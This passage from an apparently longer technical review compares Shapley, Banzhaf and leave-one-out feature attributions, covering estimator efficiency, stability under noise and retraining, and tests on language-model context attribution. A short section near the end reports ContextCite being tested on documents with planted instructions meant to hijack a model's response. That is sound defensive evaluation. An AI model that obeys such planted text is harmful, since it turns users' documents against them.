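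Another method in the comparison, FFD-RD, assumes that groups of five or more features never interact. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the cancer model and 35 times larger on DistilBERT. Interactions among that many features apparently matter little in these tree ensembles but a great deal in the neural networks, so an analyst who knows the type of model can use fewer evaluations.

The two subsets in a complementary pair are related, so they provide less information than two independent subsets would. Fumagalli and colleagues found no case in their tests where unpaired sampling did better, but they note that the theory doesn't rule it out. OddSHAP's own computing time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, so they advise limiting the number of interaction terms when there are many evaluations.

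### Deciding where to sample

Liu, Lee and colleagues show that one formula describes the error of nearly all these estimators. Let w(S) be the weight of u(S) in a feature's score, q(S) the probability of drawing S, and h(S) the prediction of a proxy. With enough evaluations, the expected squared error is about

Var[w(S) × (u(S) − h(S)) / q(S)] / m.

Plain reweighted sampling uses no proxy, so h is zero. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP fit an additive h, though their users may not think of it as a proxy. Methods that average separately over groups of subsets also have an implicit h. An analyst can reduce the error by improving h, drawing more subsets where the weighted prediction errors are large, or increasing m. The number of evaluations sufficient to make the formula accurate grows as d log² d for Leverage SHAP and d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP.

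Their estimator, EASE, chooses h and q to minimise this expression. It uses 20% of the budget on a pilot sample, from which it fits a first proxy and finds the subset sizes where that proxy has large errors. It then draws the remaining subsets mostly from those sizes and applies the same kind of correction as the proxy method above. For example, if a proxy for the all-of model has learned the 7 points for D but nothing about the phrase, its only errors are on ABC and ABCD, so EASE would draw more subsets of three and four words.

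In simulated tests with 40 features, EASE had lower errors than three earlier estimators that used the same class of proxy, so a more flexible proxy can't explain the gain. The advantage shrank when low-order interactions explained more of the output, because less was left to estimate by sampling. On six real Shapley tasks with up to 200 evaluations per feature, EASE had the lowest error over most of that range. The improvement was clear for photographs divided into 16 patches and for two data-valuation tasks, but small for three tabular models. The simulated comparison did not include OddSHAP, so it is unclear whether EASE or OddSHAP is better.

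### Training a network to produce the scores

All of these methods need new model evaluations for each prediction. Someone with a million predictions to explain might prefer a learned explainer, which does most of the computation once, during training. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to estimate an input's Shapley values in a single pass.

FastSHAP trains its network without any correct Shapley values as examples. For each training input, the network outputs scores, which FastSHAP shifts so that they add up to u(N) − u(∅). It then draws random subsets, compares the sum of the scores in each subset with the model's actual output for that subset, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. This is KernelSHAP's regression, except that it fits one network across the whole training set instead of solving a separate regression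 for each input. Weighting all subsets equally and removing the constraint on the total would train the network to produce Banzhaf values instead.

The saving depends on how many explanations people want. Suppose the training makes 100 passes over 50,000 images and evaluates 16 subsets for each image in each pass. That takes 80 million evaluations, the same number needed to compute 40,000 explanations separately at 2,000 evaluations each. Training would waste evaluations if people wanted only a few hundred explanations. It must also start again, at least in part, whenever the model changes.

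A learned explainer's error on a given input doesn't shrink unless the analyst does more work, and it may be large if the input is unlike the training data. The correction step from the proxy method could reduce this error. An additive function whose coefficients are the explainer's scores has known Shapley values, so a few hundred evaluations of the original model could both test those scores and improve them.

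### Is Banzhaf still cheaper at the same budget?

The proxy paper offers the most direct comparison because it applied the same estimators to both values, with 40 evaluations per feature. The models were random forests with at least 30 features. The table includes four earlier estimators: OFA, GELS (uses regression), ARM (reuses samples), and weighted sampling lift (averages marginal contributions).

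| Estimator | Shapley, mean relative squared error | Banzhaf, mean relative squared error | Shapley error divided by Banzhaf error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive proxy with correction | 0.00032 | 0.00015 | 2.2 |
| Tree proxy with correction | 0.000089 | 0.000062 | 1.4 |
| OFA | 0.060 | 0.053 | 1.1 |
| GELS | 0.254 | 0.114 | 2.2 |
| ARM | 0.154 | 0.051 | 3.0 |
| Weighted sampling lift | 0.0064 | 0.155 | 0.04 |

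Even with the two most accurate estimators, Banzhaf values need fewer evaluations than Shapley values, by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.2. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, Shapley estimates would need about 58 to 88 evaluations per feature to match the accuracy of Banzhaf estimates at 40. These ratios are uncertain because a few difficult datasets can dominate the means. With medians instead of means, the ratios are 1.1 for the additive proxy and 2.6 for the tree proxy.

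Weighted sampling lift gives the opposite result, probably because it draws subset sizes in a way that suits Shapley and then has to reweight them heavily for Banzhaf. The same reversal occurs with simpler methods on the spam filters. For the same number of evaluations, the relative squared error of sample reuse for Banzhaf is about 2.8 times that of sampling orders forwards and backwards for Shapley.

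Wang and Jia reported a much clearer advantage for Banzhaf. When they valued training images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the Banzhaf ranking from sample reuse stabilized much faster than the rankings from two Shapley estimators, one that samples orders and one called group testing. But both Shapley estimators predate Leverage SHAP and the corrected proxies. The test also measured how much each ranking changed as the sample grew, not how accurate it was.

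The choice of estimator now matters more than the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values. In the tests with 40 evaluations per feature, replacing Permutation SHAP with a corrected tree proxy reduced the Shapley error by a factor of 11, several times the gap between Shapley and Banzhaf. OddSHAP can reduce the error further with more evaluations, but Fumagalli and colleagues tested it only on Shapley values. EASE had some of its best results on Shapley values, while on ordinary and weighted Banzhaf values it was competitive but not always the most accurate. An analyst who prefers Shapley values for other reasons can therefore usually use them, with perhaps twice as many evaluations.

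## How much do noise and small model changes move the scores?

Even exact scores can be unstable, because the values u(S) used to compute them may change. A language model may answer differently each time it runs, retraining changes a model's parameters, and nearly identical inputs can produce different outputs. Lin and colleagues work out how far such changes can move the scores under each aggregator.

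Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf all multiply each u(S) by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights form a matrix with one row per feature and one column per subset, so the spam email needs 4 rows and 16 columns. In A's row, leave-one-out has +1 for the full email, −1 for the email without A, and zeros elsewhere. Banzhaf has +1/8 for the eight subsets with A and −1/8 for the eight without. If W is the matrix, u the original list of values and u′ the changed list, then

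‖Wu′ − Wu‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖u′ − u‖.

Bars around a list of numbers mean the square root of the sum of their squares. ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix W, the largest factor by which W can magnify a change.

| Aggregator | Spectral norm | With 4 features | With 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | √(d + 1) | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Shapley value | √(2/d) | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(d/2 − 1) | 0.5 | 0.008 |

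Leave-one-out is sensitive to noise and small model changes because every score includes the full input's value with a weight of 1. If the full email's value is one point too high, all four leave-one-out scores rise by one point, while each Shapley value rises by 1/4 of a point and each Banzhaf value by 1/8.

### The most stable choice in each family

A rule that gives every feature zero is perfectly stable and useless, so Lin and colleagues compare only rules that meet some basic conditions. Their main condition is that a feature's score must lie between its smallest and largest marginal contributions. They prove two results:

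- Among rules that also satisfy symmetry (the semivalues), Banzhaf has the smallest spectral norm and leave-one-out the largest.
- Among rules that also satisfy efficiency (the random-order values), Shapley has the smallest. The largest is just under 2, and it belongs to rules that use a single fixed order.

In the second proof, we relabel the features of an arbitrary random-order value in every possible way and average the resulting matrices. The average gives every order the same probability, so it is the Shapley value. Relabelling doesn't change a matrix's norm, and an average's norm can't exceed the largest norm among the matrices averaged. The Shapley value's norm is therefore no larger than the original value's.

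Efficiency therefore rules out the stability of Banzhaf, but it also rules out anything as unstable as leave-one-out with many features.

### Limiting the error on each subset

The spectral norm measures all 2^d errors together, but in practice it is often easier to bound each error separately. If no value is off by more than ε, a marginal contribution is off by at most 2ε, because it is the difference between two values. The same limit holds for any weighted average of marginal contributions. With d features, leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores can therefore each move by at most 2√d × ε in total (again the root of the summed squares), which is 8ε for 16 features.

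The three methods share an upper bound, but only leave-one-out can reach it, so they aren't equally stable. Suppose the full email's value is one point too high and every three-word email's value is one point too low. All four leave-one-out scores rise by 2, the Shapley values rise by 0.25 and the Banzhaf values fall by 0.125. The spectral norm gives a tighter limit for Banzhaf. If every value is off by at most ε, the whole list of values is off by at most 2^(d/2) × ε, and multiplying by Banzhaf's norm gives 2ε for any number of features. For Shapley with 16 features, calculating with the weights for each subset size gives a limit of about 2.5ε.

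Banzhaf is still the most stable of the three on this measure, but its lead over Shapley has shrunk from a factor of 45 to about 1.3 because errors in different values can be correlated. If retraining makes D worth 9 points instead of 7, half of the sixteen values rise by 2, and D's score rises by 2 under every aggregator. Averaging doesn't remove this change, and it shouldn't, because the retrained filter does treat D differently.

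### What if the errors are random?

Banzhaf's advantage is largest when the errors in the values are independent, because they then mostly cancel. But the comparison above also assumes evaluating all 2^d subsets. For 16 features, Banzhaf then averages over 65,536 noisy values, while leave-one-out uses 17. The table shows the standard deviation of a single score if each evaluation has independent noise with standard deviation σ.

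| Aggregator | Evaluations if each subset it uses is run once | Noise in a score | Noise with 1,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17 | 1.41σ | 0.16σ |
| Shapley value | 65,536 | 0.13σ | 0.08σ |
| Banzhaf value | 65,536 | 0.008σ | 0.06σ |

The last column assumes the analyst divides the 1,000 evaluations optimally for each aggregator. For leave-one-out, this means running the full input 200 times and each of the other 16 subsets 50 times. With the same budget, Banzhaf passes on about 80% as much noise as Shapley and 40% as much as leave-one-out. The exponential gap disappears because it came from the number of evaluations. The column excludes sampling error, which affects the Shapley and Banzhaf estimates but not leave-one-out.

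A score can also have little noise simply because the score is small. In the earlier version of the all-of model that adds 24 points only when all ten words are present, each word has a Shapley value of 2.4 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.05. Evaluating every subset once, with noise of one point, gives standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.063, so the noise in the Banzhaf value is larger than the value itself. The leave-one-out score is the largest relative to its noise, at 24 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Wang and Jia acknowledge that semivalues have different scales, so they prefer to compare the stability of rankings.

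### Ranking training examples

Wang and Jia study data valuation, which scores training examples instead of input features. Here u(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Neural network training starts from random parameters and uses the examples in random order, so training twice on the same examples can give different accuracies. This randomness is close to the noisy setting in which averaging helps.

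The safety margin is the smallest total change in u that could reverse the ranking of two examples. It covers only pairs in which one example beats the other by at least τ, on average, at every subset size. With 16 examples, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 10τ for Shapley and 128τ for Banzhaf. No semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf, and the few others that equal it weight odd and even subset sizes differently for no obvious reason.

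The guarantee covers only pairs in which one example is ahead of the other at every subset size. Every semivalue ranks that example higher, so Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out already agree on these pairs. In the all-of spam filter, D is ahead of A in small subsets but behind in large ones. Shapley and Banzhaf rank these two words differently, and we can't tell from the safety margin which ranking is more stable.

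Wang and Jia computed the scores on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. They measured agreement between runs with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. For leave-one-out and Shapley, fewer than 10% of the examples in the top-scoring group stayed there in every run, even when the group was half of the dataset.

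Part of this large difference could come from the estimators, since nobody can train a network on every subset of a large dataset. Sample reuse for Banzhaf uses each evaluation in every example's score, while sampling orders of the examples for Shapley uses it in at most two. With 2,000 examples and the same number of evaluations for both methods, sampling orders would pass on about 32 times as much noise. The safety margin doesn't address this, because it concerns exact scores.

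A stable ranking can also be less useful. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf did better than Shapley on eight of 13 datasets, worse on four and tied on one. On a fraud dataset, Shapley scored 0.65 and Banzhaf 0.47 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed examples and false alarms.

*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives another example in Banzhaf's favour. The researchers added points with random labels to a small two-dimensional dataset. The new points got Banzhaf values of zero and left the original points' Banzhaf values unchanged, while the original points' total Shapley value fell by over 25%. The added points mattered in very small subsets, which Shapley weights much more heavily than Banzhaf does. This is a single example, and its classifier uses only the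 five nearest points, so distant noise rarely affects it once a subset is reasonably large.

### Small changes to an input or a model

Feature attribution usually starts from a trained model that always gives the same output for the same input. Errors then come from changes to the input or the model, and there is no reason to expect them to be independent across subsets. For this setting, Lin and colleagues use the limit on each subset's error, with its shared constant of 2√d.

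Suppose a model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. Under the baseline and marginal rules, each u(S) has the same limit, so the scores change by at most 2√d × L per unit. Under the conditional rule, the limit is higher because changing the available features also changes the likely values of the hidden ones. These limits can be very loose. In one test with two perfectly correlated features, the limit for the conditional rule was infinite, although the observed changes were finite.

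The conditional rule keeps scores more stable when the model changes. Lin and colleagues built two classifiers for data in which the first two features were always equal. One had a coefficient of 5 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and the other had these coefficients swapped, so the classifiers agree on all realistic inputs. Their Shapley values were nearly identical under the conditional rule but could differ greatly under the baseline and marginal rules, which also use unrealistic inputs. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf gave similar results, so the removal rule mattered more here than the aggregator.

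Training methods can also improve stability. Lin and colleagues trained networks with weight decay, which penalises large parameters and tends to make a model's output change more gradually. On data about wine quality and handwritten digits, stronger weight decay made Shapley, Banzhaf, leave-one-out, RISE and LIME scores more stable under small changes to the inputs.

Scores should still change when a model's behaviour does. When Lin and colleagues replaced all of the wine network's parameters with random ones, the removal-based scores became almost uncorrelated with the originals. The correlation stayed around 0.5 for two gradient-based methods, which is an undesirable kind of stability.

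### Retraining with correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a gradient-boosted model changed its most important feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features carry nearly the same information, which one the model relies on more may depend on chance. The paper proves that in such cases no ranking based on a single model can be faithful to that model, stay stable under retraining and rank every pair of features, all at once. This applies to any method that explains one model, so switching from Shapley to Banzhaf wouldn't avoid it. The conditional rule can give matching scores to models that make the same predictions, but it does so by crediting features that a particular model may not use.

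Good predictions don't guarantee a stable feature ranking. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) added noise features to biological data and trained each version of a network ten times. The SHAP rankings of the original features drifted further from their starting order as the noise increased, even in networks whose test performance stayed nearly perfect.

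*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that SHAP's stability properties all come from u, and proves that two nearly identical features can get clearly different Shapley values. Symmetry doesn't prevent this because it applies only when the two features' marginal contributions are exactly equal.

One remedy is to average over models. *RoSHAP* (2026) refits the model on many resampled versions of the data, estimates the distribution of each feature's SHAP score, and ranks features higher if their scores are large and consistent. The ranking describes which features models trained on this kind of data tend to use, so it would be a poor explanation of why one particular model refused a loan.

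### Models with random outputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so u(S) can differ between evaluations of the same subset. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects the axioms. Each subset's value appears in several features' Shapley values, with positive weights in some and negative weights in others. If the analyst runs the model again each time, these terms no longer cancel, and the scores may violate efficiency, which requires them to add up to u(N) − u(∅). Reusing one stored output per subset restores efficiency.

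Storing outputs also reduces the number of model runs for the spam email from 64 to 16. But it doesn't make the individual scores less noisy, because each feature's formula uses each subset only once either way. If the analyst clears the stored outputs and reruns the model, the new scores will also add up correctly but may be quite different.

Naudot and colleagues list the dummy axiom as satisfied with or without storage, but this means only that a feature gets zero if adding it never changes the observed outputs. When the outputs are random, a word with no real influence will seldom meet this condition, so it will usually get a non-zero score. Averaging several runs of each subset reduces the problem. To explain a single response, one can instead keep it fixed and attribute its probability, as AttriBoT does. This removes the randomness from choosing words.

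### Selected subsets can change abruptly

The subset chosen by subset selection can change abruptly when u barely changes, so the method has no matrix and no comparable norm. With a size penalty of 7.9 points per word, the best subset in the all-of model is A, B and C, which is worth 24 points against a total penalty of 23.7. If the phrase were worth 23.6 points instead, the best subset would be empty. The same change lowers A's leave-one-out score by 0.4, its Shapley value by 0.13 and its Banzhaf value by 0.1.

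*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) studies a different kind of stability: whether the prediction for a selected subset stays the same when more features are added. Hard stability requires the prediction to stay the same whenever up to r features are added. Soft stability measures how often it does. Suppose the any-of filter flags emails that score at least 20 points, and a fifth word, E, lowers the score by 10. An email with A alone is flagged, and it stays flagged if B, C or D is added, but adding E lowers the score to 14 and removes the flag. A therefore fails the hard test at r = 1. If the five cases (adding nothing, B, C, D or E) are equally likely, its soft stability is 80%.

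## Do the aggregators give different explanations in practice?

The all-of and any-of filters show that the aggregators can give very different explanations, but both filters are artificial. Real models may have weaker interactions, which would make the choice of aggregator matter less. In an early systematic comparison, Covert and colleagues combined up to six removal rules with five aggregators: leave-one-out, adding one feature to an empty input, RISE, Banzhaf and Shapley. This gave 80 methods across three datasets.

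### Income predictions

The first dataset contains 12 facts about each person in a census, and a tree ensemble predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person who earned less, the Shapley, Banzhaf and add-one scores looked similar, but the leave-one-out scores differed. Covert and colleagues suggest that the model saturates, so that removing one feature has little effect when the other eleven are available.

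They then explained the predictions for 256 people and measured the average distance between the methods' scores. Shapley was relatively close to Banzhaf and about as close to leave-one-out, so leave-one-out is less of an outlier than it seemed in the single example. With 12 features, the leave-one-out score has a weight of 1/12 in the Shapley value and 1/2,048 in the Banzhaf value, so it makes sense that Shapley lies between the other two.

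RISE was far from all the others. Much of this distance may be harmless, because RISE adds the same constant to every feature's score.

The agreement between Shapley and Banzhaf fits the earlier results for shallow tree ensembles. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also say that the two often rank features similarly in practice. Shapley and Banzhaf can differ only when three or more features interact.

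### Insertion and deletion

Distances between explanations don't tell us which explanation is better. Two common tests, insertion and deletion, try to measure this by checking a method's ranking against the model:

- Deletion hides the features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall early.
- Insertion starts with everything hidden and makes the features available in the same order. A good ranking should make the output rise early.

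The area under the resulting curve is the score. For the spam filters, we can simply add up the four outputs after each step:

| Order of words | All-of, insertion (higher is better) | All-of, deletion (lower is better) | Any-of, insertion (higher is better) | Any-of, deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 55 | 21 | 103 | 69 |
| D, A, B, C | 52 | 24 | 100 | 72 |
| A, D, B, C | 45 | 7 | 117 | 79 |

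If we break ties alphabetically, Shapley gives the first order for both filters and Banzhaf gives the second. Leave-one-out gives the first for the all-of model and the second for the any-of model. Shapley's order scores three points better than Banzhaf's in every column. Covert and colleagues think these tests favour Shapley because the tests cover subsets of every size, and the Shapley value gives every size the same total weight. But the third order, which none of the three methods produces, is the best in two columns and the worst in the other two, so a ranking can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

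Covert and colleagues ran both tests on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, using a 14-layer neural network. Their explanations and tests both used the network's loss, which measures its error, so the directions are reversed, and a good ranking gives a low insertion score and a high deletion score. The table covers two removal rules. One replaces pixels with zeros, and the other approximates the conditional rule with a surrogate, a second network trained to match the first one's predictions when pixels are missing. In each row, the explanation and the test use the same rule.

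| Removal rule and test | Leave-one-out | Add one | RISE | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, insertion (lower is better) | 0.683 | 0.478 | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.134 |
| Zeros, deletion (higher is better) | 4.8 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Surrogate, insertion (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Surrogate, deletion (higher is better) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

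Leave-one-out did worst in every row. With the surrogate, its scores were mostly noise. Removing a single pixel hardly affected the loss, probably because the surrogate could infer the pixel from its neighbours. Shapley did best or nearly best in every row.

Shapley's large lead over Banzhaf is harder to interpret. If RISE hides each pixel with a 50% chance, its exact scores rank the pixels in the same order as exact Banzhaf values, so the two should get the same results. Their deletion scores with zeros were 9.5 and 5.6, so something else in the procedure must explain the difference, such as sampling error or a different way of drawing subsets for RISE. If the Banzhaf estimates were noisy, part of Shapley's lead may come from that noise rather than from the weights.

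### Tests that share a removal rule

An insertion or deletion test has to hide features too, so it needs its own removal rule. Covert and colleagues show that this choice can decide the winner. These are the deletion scores for two Shapley explanations of the same digits:

| How the test hides pixels | Shapley with zeros | Shapley with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Surrogate | 0.5 | 3.2 |
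| Separate network trained with missing pixels | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Each explanation does better than the other when the test hides pixels the same way that explanation does. The test in the last row matches neither explanation, but it isn't neutral, because its network, like the surrogate, learns to make predictions from incomplete images. It also measures how informative the pixels are, not how the original network used them.

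A similar caution applies to the third dataset, which records gene activity for 510 breast cancer patients. Covert and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to classify tumours using 100 randomly chosen genes, and ranked the genes by their effect on the model's loss over the whole dataset. They then trained new models using only the top-ranked gene, the top two, and so on up to 20, and averaged the losses. The Shapley value with the surrogate did best overall, and RISE was comparable. Scoring each gene by adding it alone to an empty input did poorly, possibly because this ignores interactions between genes. Most methods ranked the same gene, ESR1, first, so they differed in how they ranked the genes below it.

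These results are good evidence for using Shapley values to pick informative genes from this dataset. They are weaker evidence about how the original model worked, since each new model could use the selected genes differently.

### Choosing the weights to suit the test

An analyst can choose the weights to do well on a test like insertion. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) average a feature's marginal contributions separately for each subset size, as the Shapley formula does, but let the weight of each size vary. They use a form of insertion with the conditional rule. They reveal features in order of absolute score and, after each step, record the gap between the expected output and the actual prediction. A lower total gap is better.

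In a simulation with 100 correlated features and a linear model, the average total (lower is better) was 1.65 for Shapley, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. Leave-one-out did better than Shapley. Under the conditional rule, a feature that joins a small subset also gets credit for the information it carries about features correlated with it. When the other 99 features are already available, it adds little such information, so the change mostly reflects the feature's own role in the model. However, leave-one-out's estimation error was about 50% larger than Shapley's, which is why Kwon and Zou prefer an average to leave-one-out alone.

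They also tested gradient-boosted models on eight real datasets. For each, they tried 13 weightings, including Shapley, leave-one-out and add-one, and kept the one with the lowest total gap. WeightedSHAP always did better than Shapley on this test, but it could not have done worse, because Shapley was one of the 13 options.

Results on other measures are more informative. On a dataset about aircraft wings, the model's mean squared error was 0.53 with WeightedSHAP's top ten features, and no number of top Shapley features gave an error that low. On a fraud dataset, WeightedSHAP's top 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995 (1 means the model ranks every fraudulent case above every honest one), and Shapley's top features gave a lower AUC however many were used. Both rankings give the same result once all features are included, so on both datasets some of the features WeightedSHAP ranked lower made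 the predictions worse.

Kwon and Zou show that Shapley's equal weight for every subset size is often not the best choice for ranking features. Choosing weights takes little extra time. On the fraud data, it added 0.18 seconds to the 20.7 seconds needed to estimate the marginal contributions for one prediction, so each prediction can probably get its own weights. In that case, two loan applicants may receive scores that average over subsets differently, which makes the scores difficult to compare. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution, so users have to decide what to optimise.

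### Which sentences led to an answer?

Language models are a demanding test for the aggregators, because each evaluation is expensive and a prompt may contain hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, attribute a model's response, or one statement from it, to the sentences in the prompt's context:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, each with a probability of one half, and repeat this 32 times or more.
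2. For each shortened context, calculate the probability that the model would produce its original response, and convert this to log-odds.
3. Fit an additive model to the results, with a penalty that sets many of the scores to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as a version of LIME that weights all subsets equally. Its scores would therefore be the Banzhaf values of the log-odds if they were fitted without the penalty and with enough deletions.

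The penalty is useful because only a few sentences usually matter for any one statement. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of deletions needed grows roughly as k log d, so longer contexts need few extra deletions. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context with 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. They used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets:

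| Dataset | Task | Average number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Answering a question about a Wikipedia article | 166 |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from several documents | 42 |
| CNN DailyMail | Summarising a news article | 32 |

One measure was the fall in the response's log-probability after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. The other was the rank correlation between the actual effects of random deletions and the effects predicted by adding up the scores. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat every other method across the datasets and models. Leave-one-out needs one run per sentence, or about five times as many runs for a typical TyDi QA article.

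Both measures are biased, however. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose deletion matters most, because leave-one-out measures the effect of each single deletion. The rank correlation favours ContextCite, which learns its scores by predicting the effects of random deletions. So the best evidence against leave-one-out comes from deleting three or five sentences together.

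The spam filters show why results can change with the number of deletions. In the any-of model, deleting leave-one-out's top three words loses 7 points, because one of A, B and C remains, while deleting Shapley's top three loses 24. In the all-of model, deleting Banzhaf's top three words loses 31 points, while deleting the top three from either of the other two methods loses 24.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran the same kind of penalised regression with KernelSHAP's weights. ContextCite found sentences with a larger effect than this version did, especially when there were few deletions. KernelSHAP often draws contexts with almost all or almost none of the sentences, which may be an inefficient way to find a few important sentences. The result is a reason to prefer equal weights when the budget is small, but it doesn't show that exact Banzhaf values are better than exact Shapley values.

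The choice of target also affects the earlier comparison with AttriBoT. Its developers, Liu and colleagues, tested ContextCite as a way to approximate leave-one-out scores. But ContextCite's random deletions of half the context lead towards Banzhaf values, so it could do badly on that test even if it estimated its own target perfectly.

### Duplicates, pronouns and planted instructions

ContextCite's additive model may fit poorly when many sentences contain the same information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside some deletions to check the model's predictions. A model that fits poorly can still be more helpful than leave-one-out. In the any-of model, for example, Banzhaf values at least give A, B and C some credit.

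Some failures come from the probability being scored, not from the aggregator. Suppose a model answers, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite scores the second statement with the first already in place, so the model can work out the age without the context. The source of the birth year may then get almost no credit for the age. Leave-one-out and Shapley values would have the same problem if they scored the same probability.

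Attributing a response to individual words is harder than attributing it to sentences. On DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its scores for words predicted the effects of random deletions less well than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values to credit pieces of text as small as a word for helping the model predict part of the response. Shapley and Banzhaf scores can differ more when interactions are stronger, so results for sentences may not hold for words.

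Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on documents in which they had planted text to take control of a model's response, so the correct attribution was known. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out might also do well on this test, because a planted instruction often changes the response without help from other sentences. Duplicate instructions would better test the difference between the two methods.

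### Comparisons on retrieved documents

Systems that search for documents before answering a question give the aggregators few features to score, often fewer than ten. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimates Shapley values for n documents using 2^n or 10n model calls, whichever is fewer. This covers every subset when there are five or fewer documents, but only 100 of the 1,024 subsets when there are ten.

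Several recent studies use such systems to compare aggregators, but their results are difficult to combine. *PICASO* (2025) compared leave-one-out with adding one passage to an empty context, using a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba2 model and questions from the MS MARCO dataset. Leave-one-out was more precise at selecting relevant passages, whereas on the MNIST digits, adding one pixel had done better than removing one. The results differ possibly because a passage containing the answer sometimes has no substitute, unlike a single pixel. *PICASO* also found that leave-one-out worked better when the passages were combined in a way that removed the effect of their order.

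Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, report that leave-one-out gives near-zero scores to duplicated sentences and that Shapley values avoid this problem. Their u is the output of a small network (3 million parameters) that predicts how useful a set of sentences is. They trained it so that sentences people had marked as relevant would get higher Shapley values than others. We should therefore expect Shapley values to work well with this network, and the comparison doesn't show how a language model itself uses duplicates.

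*MaxShapley* (2025) found that changing the output can save more computation than changing the estimator. When each subset of sources produces a new answer and a language model has to judge it, the judgements add noise to u. MaxShapley instead keeps the displayed answer, divides it into key points and asks a language model how well each source supports each point. It gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than leave-one-out, sampled Shapley values and KernelSHAP on all three datasets:

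| Comparison with MaxShapley | Tokens needed for similar quality |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, choosing sources on MuSiQue | At least 15 times as many |
| Sampling methods, choosing sources on MuSiQue | 15 to 20 times as many |
| KernelSHAP, ranking sources on MuSiQue and HotpotQA | 7 to 9 times as many |
| KernelSHAP, ranking sources on MS MARCO | 4 times as many |

The ranking results measure agreement with Shapley values computed from all subsets, so they don't show whether Shapley is the right target. A source can also support a key point that the model took from somewhere else. MaxShapley's scores are suited to crediting publishers whose work supports an answer, but deleting sources is a more direct way to find out what caused the model to give that answer.

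Studies of payment also tend to assume that Shapley values are the correct standard. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) had a language model summarise eight product reviews at a time, for 48 queries about 24 products. Relative to the Shapley values, dividing the credit equally gave an error of over 150% on average, and dividing it by each review's relevance to the query gave over 30%. Percentage errors look especially bad when the Shapley share is small. If a review's Shapley share is 2%, an equal share of 12.5% is an error of 525%. Even so, dividing by relevance came much closer to the Shapley values than dividing equally.

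The ContextCite comparison does not include subset search. Cohen-Wang and colleagues select subsets by keeping the highest-scoring sentences rather than searching for the best combination. Giving Llama-3-8B only these sentences improved its answers on two question-answering datasets, probably because it had fewer distractions. When several high-scoring sentences contain the same information, a direct search might find a smaller set.

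### Does the aggregator matter more than the removal rule?

The MNIST results allow a rough comparison. The second column of this table shows results for the Shapley value with different removal rules. The third shows results for different aggregators with the removal rule that gave the best Shapley score in each test.

| How the test hides pixels | Shapley deletion scores across five removal rules | Deletion scores across five aggregators |
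|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 4.4 to 10.3 | 4.8 to 10.3 |
| Surrogate | 0.5 to 3.2 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Separate network trained with missing pixels | 0.7 to 3.7 | 0.3 to 3.7 |

The choices of aggregator and removal rule appear to matter about equally, but the low end of every range in the last column comes from leave-one-out. Switching from Shapley to Banzhaf lowered the score somewhat less than the worst change of removal rule did in the first two tests and slightly more in the third, though sampling error may explain part of the drop. The scores measure the quality of the rankings, so two very different explanations could get the same score.

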